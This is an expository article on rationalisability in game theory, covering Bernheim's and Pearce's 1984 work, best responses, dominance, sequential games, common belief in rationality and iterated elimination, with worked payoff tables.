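# Rationalisability in simultaneous and sequential games

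## Games, beliefs and best responses

In game theory, a strategy is rationalisable if a rational player could choose it while holding beliefs about the other players that are consistent with everyone being rational, everyone believing that everyone is rational, and so on without end. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed the idea independently in 1984, Bernheim in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Economists at the time mostly worked with Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one against what the others actually do. Rationalisability is a weaker requirement, because a player's beliefs about the others must be defensible but can be wrong.

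Rationalisability is simplest in games where everyone chooses at once. When players move in turn, they see some of what the others do before choosing, and an unexpected move can force them to revise their beliefs.

### Players, payoffs and tables

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy profile is a list with one strategy for each player. The profile determines the outcome of the game, and therefore each player's payoff.

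Payoffs are numbers that represent preferences, and people can care about more than their own money. Bonanno's (2015) open-access textbook gives an example from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that contestant gets everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing is the obvious choice for Sarah only if she cares about nothing except her own winnings. If she would rather share the prize than take all of it, and would rather Steven get the money than nobody, then splitting is better for her whatever he does. This is a different game because the payoffs have changed, even though the rules and prizes are the same.

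When players choose without knowing what the others have chosen, a table can describe the whole game. In the table below, Ann picks the row, Bob picks the column, and the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: u** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: d** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Conjectures and best responses

Ann does not know what Bob will do, but she has a conjecture, which assigns a probability to each of his strategies (or, with more than two players, to each combination of the others' strategies). To find the expected payoff of one of her strategies, she multiplies each payoff it could bring by the probability of getting it and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) works through this calculation for a player with Ann's payoffs who gives l a probability of 0.9 and r a probability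 of 0.1. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 for u and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for d.

So u is Ann's best response to that conjecture: no other strategy of hers has a higher expected payoff under it. In symbols, a strategy s of player i is a best response to a conjecture p if

Σ p(t) · uᵢ(s, t) ≥ Σ p(t) · uᵢ(s′, t) for every strategy s′ that player i has,

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and t runs over everything the others might do. If Ann gives l a probability of p, then u is worth 3p to her and d is worth 1 − p. She does best with u when p is above one quarter and with d when it is below. At exactly one quarter both are best responses.

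In this literature, a player is rational if she chooses a best response to her own conjecture. Bernheim took this standard from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty, which were not devised specifically for games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker making the same point, that for the person deciding, other people's actions are uncertain facts about the world, like natural disasters. Unlike with a natural disaster, however, Ann can use what she knows about Bob's payoffs and rationality to help predict what he will do. Her prediction need not be correct for her to be rational. Playing d when she is nearly sure of r is as rational as playing u when she is nearly sure of l.

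Players may also choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's ordinary, or pure, strategies. In matching pennies, the usual example, two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a player who picks heads with probability 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 whatever the opponent does, so the opponent gains nothing from knowing the plan. Whether people really randomise is disputed. On another reading, the player has already made up her mind, and the probabilities describe how unsure the others are about her choice.

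A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy yields a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so it is a bad choice under any conjecture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects, so cooperating is strictly dominated.

A mixed strategy can strictly dominate a strategy that no pure strategy dominates. Suppose Ann has a safe strategy that gives her a payoff of 1 against both l and r, a second that gives 3 against l and 0 against r, and a third that gives 0 against l and 3 against r. Neither risky strategy dominates the safe one, because each does worse than it in one of the two cases. But if Ann tosses a coin to choose between the risky strategies, her expected payoff is 1.5 against either l or r, so the safe strategy is strictly dominated.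 A strictly dominated strategy is not a best response to any conjecture, because an alternative that gives more in every case also gives more in any weighted average of the cases.

Weak dominance is a less serious defect than strict dominance. A strategy is weakly dominated if it is never better than some other strategy and is worse in at least one case. Suppose Sarah cares only about her own winnings. If Steven splits, she gets $100,000 by stealing and $50,000 by splitting; if he steals, she gets nothing either way. Splitting is therefore weakly dominated by stealing. But if she is certain that he will steal, splitting is a best response because she can't do better by stealing. Bernheim therefore held that a weakly dominated choice is not strictly irrational. It seems implausible, though, that anyone would be so certain.

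### Trees and complete plans

Chess players move in turn rather than simultaneously, as do most people who bargain or compete. Games played in sequence are naturally drawn as trees. Each branching point is assigned to the player who moves there, each branch is a possible move, and the payoffs are listed at the ends of the final branches. A game has perfect information if every player knows all the earlier moves when it is their turn.

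In a game tree, a strategy is a complete plan of what a player does at every point where that player may have to move. One of Bonanno's examples shows how much a strategy must specify. Ann moves first and chooses a or b. After a, Bob chooses between c, which ends the game with payoffs of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob, and d, which ends it with 0 for both. After b, Bob can play e, which ends the game with payoffs of 3 and 1, or f, which gives Ann another move. She then chooses between g, with payoffs of 1 and 2, and h, with payoffs of 1 and 0.

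Bob must plan a reply to a and a reply to b, so he has four strategies: ce, de, cf and df. Ann also has four, because each of her strategies includes her opening move and what she would do if she had to move again. The following table represents the tree.

| | ce | de | cf | df |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ag** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **ah** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **bg** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
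| **bh** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The top two rows are identical because Ann never faces the choice between g and h if she opens with a. Bonanno gives several reasons for including that choice in her strategy anyway. Ann might play b by mistake, or she might be writing instructions for someone who plays on her behalf. A strategy can also be read as Bob's belief about what Ann would do, and this reading matters most for what follows. After b, Bob gets 1 if he ends the game with e. If he plays f, he gets 2 if Ann would then play g, and 0 if she would play h. Ann gets 1 in both cases, so she is indifferent between g and h. But Bob's reply to b depends on which of them he expects, and his reply determines whether b gives Ann 3 or 1, so her opening move may depend on a choice she never makes.

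The play is the sequence of moves actually made. Different strategy profiles can produce the same play. For example, (ag, cf) and (ah, cf) both lead to a followed by c.

The table also leaves out any chance to change a plan as the game unfolds because, as the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* explains, it treats each player as choosing once and for all. In the tree, players reach their decisions one at a time, and a plan that looked harmless at the start may look foolish when a player has to carry it out.

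### Equilibrium and the empty threat

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others are actually using. The first table above has two in pure strategies, (u, l) and (d, r). Both players prefer (u, l) to (d, r), but neither can move the game from (d, r) to (u, l) alone. If Ann switches to u while Bob stays with r, her payoff falls from 1 to 0. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because one of the two players would always have done better by showing the other side. It has one in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses heads half the time. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

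In sequential games, some of these equilibria look wrong. Bonanno describes a monopolist that earns $5 million a year from its market and a rival that is thinking of entering. If the rival stays out, it makes $1 million elsewhere. If it enters, the monopolist can fight a price war, which leaves both firms with nothing, or accommodate the rival, which leaves each with $2 million. The rival moves first, and its payoff comes first in the table.

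| | Fight if entered | Accommodate if entered |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Entering and accommodating form a Nash equilibrium, and so do staying out and fighting. If the monopolist will fight, the rival gets 1 by staying out and 0 by entering, so it stays out. If the rival stays out, the monopolist gets 5 whatever it plans, so planning to fight does not lower its payoff. But the threat to fight is empty, because once the rival has entered, the monopolist gets 0 from a price war and 2 from accommodating. A rival that can work this out has no reason to be deterred.

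The economist Reinhard Selten supplied the standard remedy, in work that Rasmusen (2005) traces to 1965. A subgame consists of a decision point and everything after it in the tree, provided that the players can always tell whether they are inside it. A profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Only the monopolist moves in the subgame after entry, and fighting is not a best response there, so the equilibrium with the empty threat is not subgame perfect.

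With perfect information, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria by starting at the last moves. The monopolist, if it comes to move, prefers 2 to 0 and accommodates. Entry is therefore worth 2 to the rival, which would get 1 by staying out, so it enters. The same procedure works on longer trees, one layer at a time, although ties can leave more than one answer. In the tree with Ann and Bob, suppose that Ann would play g at her last move. Bob then answers b with f, which makes b worth only 1 to Ann, so she opens with a. If she would play h instead, Bob answers b with e, so she opens with b and gets 3. Backward induction therefore yields the profiles (ag, cf) and (bh, ce), but not the table's three other pure-strategy Nash equilibria.

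### The question of 1984

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. In the first table, if Ann is confident that Bob will play r and Bob is confident that Ann will play u, she plays d, he plays l, and both get 0. Neither made a mistake in reasoning, since each chose a best response to a conjecture, but both conjectures were wrong. To rule this out, one has to explain how players would arrive at correct conjectures.

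Bernheim examined the likely sources and found that rationality alone supplies none of them. Repeating the game does not help. If the players are unaware of the repetition, nothing links one round to the next. If they are aware of it, the whole series is a larger game that they play only once. Talking beforehand works better, because players who have agreed on a Nash equilibrium have no reason to break the agreement as long as they expect the others to keep it. Even then, a player could expect the other to break it because he thinks the other expects him to do the same. Bernheim thought this improbable in such a setting, but not irrational.

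The remaining possibility is convention, which Bernheim examined with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives tend to go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. A native who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go if each knows the other's habit. Bernheim concluded that expecting equilibrium is a hypothesis about psychology, and that it is more believable in some games than in others. His argument is strongest when strangers play a game once, and much weaker when the players share a history or culture that leads them all to the same answer.

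He then asked whether rationality alone, without any such hypothesis, limits what players may expect and therefore what they may choose. Pearce asked what can be inferred about the outcome from the players' rationality and information. Rationality rules out strictly dominated strategies, because no conjecture supports them. If Ann also believes that Bob is rational, she cannot consistently expect him to play such a strategy. Bob can reason in the same way about her, and each can take the other's reasoning into account. The remaining question is how much rationality excludes when players need not predict each other correctly.

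## How consistent beliefs justify a strategy

Bernheim assumed that the players' payoffs and their rationality are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Ann can therefore expect Bob to do only what some conjecture of his would justify.

To justify a strategy s, Ann needs a conjecture about Bob's play that makes s a best response. Each strategy she thinks Bob might play must in turn be a best response for him to some conjecture about her play. Each strategy of Ann's that Bob's conjecture gives weight to then needs the same kind of justification. If this chain of justifications can continue indefinitely, s is rationalisable.

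*Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) recasts this as a contest between a defender of the strategy s and a challenger. The defender names a conjecture that makes s a best response. The challenger then picks any strategy to which the conjecture gives positive probability, and the defender must justify that strategy in the same way. The defender loses if they can't. The strategy s is rationalisable exactly when the defender can always continue.

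### Beliefs about beliefs

Bernheim's formal definition represents these justifications with a "system of beliefs". For Ann, the system contains a set Θ(Bob) of the strategies she thinks Bob might play, a set Θ(Bob, Ann) of the strategies she thinks Bob might think she might play, and so on for longer chains. With more players there are more chains, because Ann may have views about what Bob thinks Carol will do. No player appears twice in a row in a chain, since it makes little sense to have a conjecture about one's own conjecture.

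The system is consistent if every strategy in every set has a justification one step further along. In symbols, take any chain that ends with player m, and any strategy t in the set Θ(…, m). Then

t must be a best response for m to some conjecture that gives weight only to strategies in Θ(…, m, n), for each other player n.

A strategy is rationalisable for Ann if it is a best response to a conjecture that gives weight only to strategies in the first sets of a consistent system, such as Θ(Bob). Two strategies in the same set can have different justifications. For example, Ann may think Bob will play l if he expects one thing of her and r if he expects another, without knowing which he expects.

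This definition involves infinitely many sets, but a shorter one, which Halpern and Pass (2018) attribute to Pearce in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, uses only one set of strategies for each player. Every strategy in a player's set must be a best response to some conjecture that assigns positive probability only to strategies in the other players' sets. It must be best among all the player's strategies, including those outside the set. A strategy is rationalisable if it belongs to a set in some collection that meets these conditions.

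The textbook chapter *Rationalizability* proves that the two forms are equivalent. Given a consistent system of beliefs, let one set contain the strategy Ann set out to justify and all of her strategies that appear at any level, and let a second set contain all of Bob's strategies that appear at any level. Each strategy in these sets has a supporting conjecture, and the strategies in that conjecture are also in the sets. Conversely, given such sets, Ann can form a consistent system of beliefs by using the same supporting conjecture each time a strategy comes up in her reasoning.

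A rationalisable strategy is a best response to a conjecture about the other players' rationalisable strategies. This description uses the term it defines, but the circularity can be removed by considering families of strategy sets, with one set for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to some conjecture about the other players' strategies in the same family. If two families meet this condition, so does the family that combines them, because each strategy is still a best response to the conjecture that supported it before. There is therefore a largest such family, and the strategies in it are the rationalisable ones.

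The strategies that players use in a Nash equilibrium always form a family of this kind, since each is a best response to the others. Hammond (1991) proves this in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, and the proof also covers any pure strategy that has positive probability in a mixed equilibrium. Every equilibrium strategy is therefore rationalisable, but many rationalisable strategies are not part of any equilibrium.

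### Four strategies each

Bernheim illustrated the difference with a game in which each player has four strategies. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 | Bob: b3 | Bob: b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: a1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: a2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: a3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann: a4** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

The only Nash equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, is (a2, b2), which gives each player a payoff of 3. Ann can justify playing a2 by expecting Bob to play b2, which he would do if he expected her to play a2.

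Ann can also justify a1, which is her best response if she expects b3. Bob would play b3 if he expected a3. He could expect a3 if he thought that Ann expected b1, and she could expect b1 if she thought that Bob expected a1. The reasoning is then back at a1 and can repeat for ever. This cycle justifies each strategy in it, so a1, a3, b1 and b3 are all rationalisable. Adding the equilibrium strategies gives the largest family of sets, {a1, a2, a3} for Ann and {b1, b2, b3} for Bob. These sets exclude b4 because no conjecture justifies it, and a4 because Ann can justify it only if she gives some probability to b4.

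The cycle supports all four profiles made up of these strategies, which are the corners of the table once a4 and b4 are gone.

| Strategies played | Ann expects | Bob expects | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | b3 | a1 | 0, 7 |
| a1, b3 | b3 | a3 | 7, 0 |
| a3, b1 | b1 | a1 | 7, 0 |
| a3, b3 | b1 | a3 | 0, 7 |

In each corner, one player guesses correctly and gets 7, while the other guesses wrongly and gets 0. Both play a best response to what they expect. When Ann plays a1, she believes that Bob is rational but mistaken about her, because she thinks he expects a3. In the equilibrium, neither player has to believe that the other is mistaken.

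Bernheim pointed out that if the players are equally likely to outguess each other, each gets 3.5 on average from the corner outcomes, compared with 3 in equilibrium. Both would agree to rule out their equilibrium strategies if they could, and he thought that two aggressive players might avoid those strategies by temperament.

The average does not, however, give either player a reason to choose a corner strategy. If Ann thinks that b1 and b3 are equally likely, a1 and a3 are each worth 3.5 to her, but a2 is worth 5. If she expects Bob to play either b1 or b3, a1 is a best response only if she gives b3 a probability of at least 5/7, or about 0.71. Bob needs to be just as confident to play b1 or b3. Each of them must therefore expect at least 5 from a contest in which the payoffs always add up to 7, so at least one of them is overconfident. Rationalisability permits this because it does not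 limit how confident a player may be about a choice that the other could justify.

### Certainty and doubt

The cycle uses point beliefs, in which every player is certain of what the others will do, certain of what they expect, and so on. Bernheim called a strategy point rationalisable if such beliefs can justify it. He used point beliefs in the example because they are easy to follow, but thought that players would generally be unsure.

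Some strategies are justified only if a player is uncertain what her opponent will do. Suppose one of Ann's two risky strategies still pays 3 only against l and the other 3 only against r, but her safe strategy now pays 2 instead of 1. If she is certain of Bob's choice, one of the risky strategies is better than the safe one. If she thinks l and r are equally likely, each risky strategy is worth 1.5 and the safe one is best. Suppose also that Bob gets the same payoff whatever happens, so both l and r are rationalisable for him. Ann's safe strategy is then rationalisable but not point rationalisable. Allowing players to randomise, by contrast, makes no additional pure strategies rationalisable. Bernheim proved that any pure strategy in a rationalisable mixed strategy is itself rationalisable.

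Point beliefs can still justify some odd choices. Bernheim credits the economist Mark Machina with a game in which two players each name a positive integer. The player with the lower number wins 1 and the other loses 1, and both get 0 if they name the same number. Naming 1 can never lose, and it is the only choice that seems sensible. Yet Ann can justify naming 50 if she is certain that Bob will name 51, because she would then win, which is the best possible result. Bob can justify 51 by being certain that Ann will name 52, and so on upwards. Unlike in the four-strategy game, this chain of beliefs never returns to its starting point, but each number is justified by the next, so every positive integer is rationalisable. Every number above 1 is weakly dominated by 1. To exclude such choices, Bernheim proposed a stricter version of rationalisability in which players always allow for a small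 chance of every strategy.

With three or more players, the definition must also specify whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Bernheim ruled this out, arguing that people who choose separately cannot affect one another. The textbook chapter allows it and gives an example in which allowing it makes a difference. Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and Carol chooses among four options. All three receive the same payoff.

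| Carol's option | U, L | U, R | D, L | D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M1** | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **M2** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **M3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **M4** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If Carol assigns probability 1/2 to each of (U, L) and (D, R), her expected payoff is 4 from M1, M2 or M3 and 3 from M4, so M2 is a best response. Ann can justify either of her strategies by expecting Carol to play M2 and Bob to make the matching choice, and Bob can justify either of his by expecting the same of Carol and Ann, so M2 is rationalisable.

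Suppose Carol must treat the choices of Ann and Bob as independent, assigning probability p to U and q to L. The value of M2 is always halfway between the values of M1 and M3, so M2 can be a best response only if all three are equal. This requires pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so q = 1 − p. The value of M2 is then 8p(1 − p), which is at most 2, so M4 is better.

Carol can also reasonably assume that Ann's and Bob's choices are correlated. If they went to the same school or read the same newspaper, she may think that their choices will match, even though neither can influence the other. In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) thought independence appropriate for a laboratory where the players sit in separate rooms, but preferred correlated conjectures where players might respond to shared signals that the description of the game leaves out. The distinction doesn't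 apply to two-player games, because each player has only one opponent.

### Common belief in rationality

Rationalisability describes how one player could defend a choice. Brandenburger and Dekel, and separately Tan and Werlang (1988) in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, connected it to what a whole group of players can do. Players have common belief in rationality when everyone is certain that all the players are rational, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on. Rational players with this common belief choose rationalisable strategies, and any profile of rationalisable strategies can occur under these conditions. This form of the result allows a player to believe that the other players' choices are correlated. Tan and Werlang showed that obtaining the narrower set defined by Bernheim and Pearce requires the further assumption that everyone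 believes the players act independently, believes that everyone else believes this, and so on.

The proof uses a model of what the players do and believe, made up of a set of possible states. Each state specifies every player's strategy and the probability that every player gives to each state. The table of corner profiles above is a small model with four states. In the state where the players choose a1 and b1, Ann is certain that they are in the state with a1 and b3, and Bob is certain of the true state.

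The first claim is that common belief in rationality leads to rationalisable strategies. To prove it, we collect the strategies played in all states where the players are rational and have common belief in rationality. Each of these strategies is a best response to its player's conjecture. The player is certain that the others are rational and share this common belief, so the conjecture gives weight only to states of the same kind. The collected strategies therefore justify one another and satisfy the short definition of rationalisability.

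To prove the converse, we build a model with one version of Ann for each of her rationalisable strategies. Each version plays her strategy and holds a conjecture that supports it. Bob's versions are defined in the same way. Every version of Ann believes that whenever Bob plays a given strategy, he is the version attached to it, and vice versa. All the versions are rational and give weight only to rational versions, so common belief in rationality holds throughout the model. The corner profiles are a small example. Both players are rational and there is common belief in rationality in all four states, even though in each state one player is wrong about the other's choice.

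Bernheim wrote of common knowledge, which differs from common belief because only true things can be known. But Apt (2007), in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, proved that common knowledge of rationality allows the same strategies as rationality and common belief in rationality. In his framework, players with knowledge never rule out the true state, but they can still act on a conjecture that gives it no weight.

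Brandenburger and Dekel also found that the strategies that are rationalisable with correlated conjectures are exactly those played in a posteriori equilibria. In such an equilibrium, an imagined mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player, and the players may hold different opinions about how the mediator chooses. Every player has reason to follow each possible recommendation, including one that the player had thought impossible. Most applications in economics also assume that players start from the same probabilities. Rationality does not imply this, and without this assumption players can reason correctly and still expect different things.

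The theorem also covers many games with infinitely many strategies, such as those in which firms can set any price in a range. Tan and Werlang assumed that payoffs change continuously with the strategies and that strategy sets are compact. A range of prices is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Zoble gives a full proof for two-player games of this kind and extends the result to some games in which payoffs jump. The hard part is building the model, which requires choosing a supporting conjecture for each of infinitely many strategies in a way that leaves all the probabilities well defined. This is not always possible. Zoble assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, and constructs a game with a rationalisable strategy that is incompatible with common belief in rationality.

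### Where expectations of equilibrium come from

The theorem supports Bernheim's view that expecting an equilibrium is a psychological hypothesis. In his four-strategy game, common belief in rationality is compatible with every corner, so predicting (a2, b2) requires a further assumption. Bernheim quoted the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had remarked that if your opponent might depart from the equilibrium, it can be rational for you to depart from it too. Bernheim added that people who try to outsmart each other, and assume that others are doing the same, may be more common than people who all regard the equilibrium as the obvious choice.

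Hammond makes a similar point with an example from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, and Professor Moriarty is about to follow in a faster one. Holmes can get off at Canterbury, the only stop, or go on to Dover, and Moriarty catches him if they choose the same station. In the only equilibrium, both men choose at random, and Holmes escapes with probability 0.52. In Conan Doyle's story, he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Hammond suggests that Holmes's chance of escape may have been better than 0.52, because he could have predicted that Moriarty would hurry to Dover to cut him off. All the choices in this game are rationalisable, so rationalisability allows Holmes to act on such a prediction.

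If a game has several equilibria, players who all expect equilibrium play may still not reach an equilibrium. Bernheim described three players who all expect one of two equilibria. One player might think that the second expects one equilibrium and the third expects the other. Her best response to the strategies she therefore expects from them may belong to neither equilibrium. Economists have proposed many refinements of Nash equilibrium to narrow the choice. Bernheim replied that even a rule that always selected a single equilibrium would be a hypothesis about psychology, and would predict behaviour only if it captured something people already found obvious.

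Defenders of equilibrium can accept most of this and argue that players often do share expectations. Hammond considers a Nash equilibrium plausible when the players have good reason to share the expectations behind it. One such reason is an agreement made before play, and Brandenburger and Dekel describe this justification as probably the most common view of Nash equilibrium at the time. Bernheim noted, however, that the negotiations are presumably a game as well, so the same problem may arise there.

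Shared expectations may also come from experience. According to the textbook chapter, people who repeatedly take part in the same situation can learn what others do from the steady pattern they observe. Bernheim's objection to repetition is weaker when people meet a new opponent each time, as drivers do on a road, because they have little reason to treat the series as one larger game.

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* proves that the conjectures of two players form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. An agreement or a well-established convention can provide that knowledge, but it is missing at the corners of Bernheim's game. For example, when Ann plays a1 and Bob plays b1, she thinks that he expects a3. If she learned that he actually expects a1, she would predict b1 and switch to a3.

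## Eliminating strategies round by round

A chain of justifications proves that one strategy is rationalisable but does not show which others are. Finding them all is easier by starting with every strategy and removing the ones that nobody could justify.

In the first round, each player loses every strategy that is not a best response to any conjecture. In the second, each player loses every strategy that is a best response only to conjectures that give weight to strategies already gone. The rounds continue until one of them removes nothing. In symbols, let Sᵢ⁰ contain all of player i's strategies. After round k, player i has left

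Sᵢᵏ = the strategies that are best responses to some conjecture that gives weight only to strategies in Sⱼᵏ⁻¹, for each other player j.

In a finite game, the procedure eventually stops because there are only finitely many strategies to remove. It never removes all of a player's strategies, because every conjecture has at least one best response.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, prove that the strategies that survive elimination are exactly the rationalisable ones. A rationalisable strategy is a best response to a conjecture about the other players' rationalisable strategies, so it cannot be eliminated while those strategies remain. This means no rationalisable strategy can be the first to be eliminated, and so all of them survive. Conversely, when the procedure stops, every remaining strategy is a best response to a conjecture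 about the other players' remaining strategies, which makes it rationalisable by definition.

Each round also requires a stronger assumption than the last. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the first round requires only that each player is rational. The second also requires each player to know that the others are rational, the third requires each to know that everyone knows this, and so on.

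### The dominance lemma

There are infinitely many conjectures, so nobody can test a strategy against each one. A lemma that Pearce proved in 1984 makes this unnecessary. In a finite game, a strategy is never a best response if and only if some other strategy, possibly mixed, strictly dominates it.

If an alternative is better than s whatever Bob does, it is also better on average under any conjecture, so s is never a best response. The converse is more surprising, because when s is never a best response, the alternative that is better for Ann may change from one conjecture to the next. The lemma guarantees that a single mixture is better than s whatever Bob does.

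The proof is easiest to follow on a graph. Suppose Bob has two strategies, l and r. Each of Ann's strategies is a point, with her payoff against l on the horizontal axis and her payoff against r on the vertical axis. The two risky strategies from earlier are at (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a safe strategy that gives her 2 against either is at (2, 2). Ann can reach any point in the triangle between these three by mixing them. A strategy that strictly dominated the safe one would lie above it and to its right, and no point in the triangle does.

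The triangle and the region above and to the right of (2, 2) are both convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line can always pass between two convex sets that do not overlap. Here the line x + y = 4 does so. Dividing its two coefficients by their sum gives probabilities of one half for l and one half for r, which form a conjecture. Under this conjecture, every point on the line has an expected payoff of 2 and every point Ann can reach has 2 or less, so the safe strategy is a best response.

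The same steps work for any strategy that no mixture strictly dominates. The coefficients can always serve as probabilities, because the region of better points extends without limit upwards and to the right, and a negative coefficient would put part of that region on the wrong side of the line. When Bob has more than two strategies, the graph has more dimensions and a flat surface, or hyperplane, replaces the line.

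Tossing a coin between the risky strategies gives Ann expected payoffs of (1.5, 1.5). If the safe strategy gives her only 1, this point is above and to the right of (1, 1), so the sets overlap, no line separates them, and the safe strategy is not a best response to any conjecture. If the safe strategy gives her exactly 1.5, the coin toss only matches it, so the safe strategy is still a best response when Ann thinks l and r are equally likely.

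Sun (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, also gives a proof using an imaginary zero-sum game. Ann chooses a mixture to maximise her gain over s, while an adversary chooses the conjecture to minimise it. This game has an equilibrium. If s is never a best response, Ann can make a gain against any conjecture, so her equilibrium gain is positive. The adversary's equilibrium conjecture is the worst one for Ann's equilibrium mixture, so that mixture beats s against every conjecture, including those that assign probability 1 to one of Bob's strategies. It therefore strictly dominates s.

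By the lemma, no conjecture of Ann's could support a strategy that a mixture strictly dominates, even if she never randomises. Osborne and Rubinstein use this to answer a possible objection to the test, which is that it relies on mixed strategies when people may not really choose by tossing coins.

### Two rounds on Bernheim's game

In Bernheim's game, where each player has four strategies, the first round eliminates only b4. An even mixture of b1 and b3 gives Bob a higher payoff than b4 whatever the other player chooses. No pure strategy dominates b4, since b1 does worse against a3, b2 against a4, and b3 against a1.

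| Bob's payoff against | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Half b1, half b3** | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |

Sun reaches the same conclusion by looking directly at Bob's conjectures. If Bob gives a4 a probability above one half, b3 is better than b4; otherwise, b2 is better than b4. Bob needs a different pure strategy in each case, whereas the mixture is better than b4 in both.

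In the second round, Ann's strategy a4 is eliminated. It was a best response while she could be confident of b4, against which it gives her 10. Against b1, b2 and b3 it gives her 0, while a2 gives her 5, 3 and 5. The procedure then stops, because the belief cycle supports a1, a3, b1 and b3, and the equilibrium supports a2 and b2.

Strategies a1 and a3 are both rationalisable, but they need different conjectures. Ann is indifferent between them only if she thinks b1 and b3 are equally likely, and a2 is then better than either, so a mixture of a1 and a3 is never a best response. Brandl and Brandt (2026) build on this difference in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*. They consider rules that select each player's plausible strategies in a two-player game and in every smaller game made by deleting strategies from it. If each plausible strategy must be a best response to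 some conjecture, and plausible strategies must stay plausible when implausible ones are deleted, the most permissive rule selects the rationalisable strategies. If a single conjecture must support all of a player's plausible strategies, the prediction narrows to the strategies of a Nash equilibrium in almost all games. In Bernheim's game, any rule that met this stronger requirement would select only a2 and b2.

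### What the later rounds depend on

The second round requires Ann to be certain that Bob will not play b4. Such certainty can matter a lot. An exercise in *Rationalizability* has the following payoffs.

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: u** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: d** | 0, 1 | 0, 10,000 |

Ann's u strictly dominates d. Once d is eliminated, l gives Bob 1 and r gives him 0, so only (u, l) survives. Now consider a version in which each player has a 0.001 probability of playing the other strategy by mistake. Ann still means to play u, but Bob's expected payoff is now about 10 from r and about 1 from l, so the only rationalisable profile becomes (u, r). The procedure is sound in both versions, but the first is a poor model of any situation in which Bob even slightly doubts that Ann will play u.

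Longer eliminations require stronger assumptions about what the players believe. In another exercise from the same chapter, Alice and Bob each choose a whole number from 0 to 100 as their arrival time for a meeting. Each loses the square of the difference between the two times, and whoever arrives strictly earlier gains 2. Arriving at 99 is better than arriving at 100 whatever the other does. If the other arrives at 100, arriving at 99 yields 2 − 1 = 1 rather than 0, and if the other arrives earlier, 99 is closer. With 100 gone, the same argument removes 99, then 98, and after a hundred rounds only 0 is left. The first round assumes only that both players are rational, but the last requires about a hundred layers of beliefs about each other's rationality, so the prediction that both arrive at 0 is much less secure than the prediction that neither arrives at 100.

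In many other games, the procedure removes little or nothing. In matching pennies, for example, both strategies survive for both players.

### Three players and correlated conjectures

When Ann's only opponent is Bob, the weights from the separating hyperplane are probabilities for Bob's strategies. If Carol plays against both Ann and Bob, there is a weight for each combination of their strategies, and the proof does not ensure that these weights are consistent with Ann and Bob choosing independently. The lemma therefore holds for three or more players only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.

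If conjectures must be independent, a strategy may never be a best response and still not be strictly dominated. Carol's option M2 in the earlier three-player game is an example. No mixture strictly dominates it, because it is a best response when she gives (U, L) and (D, R) a probability of one half each.

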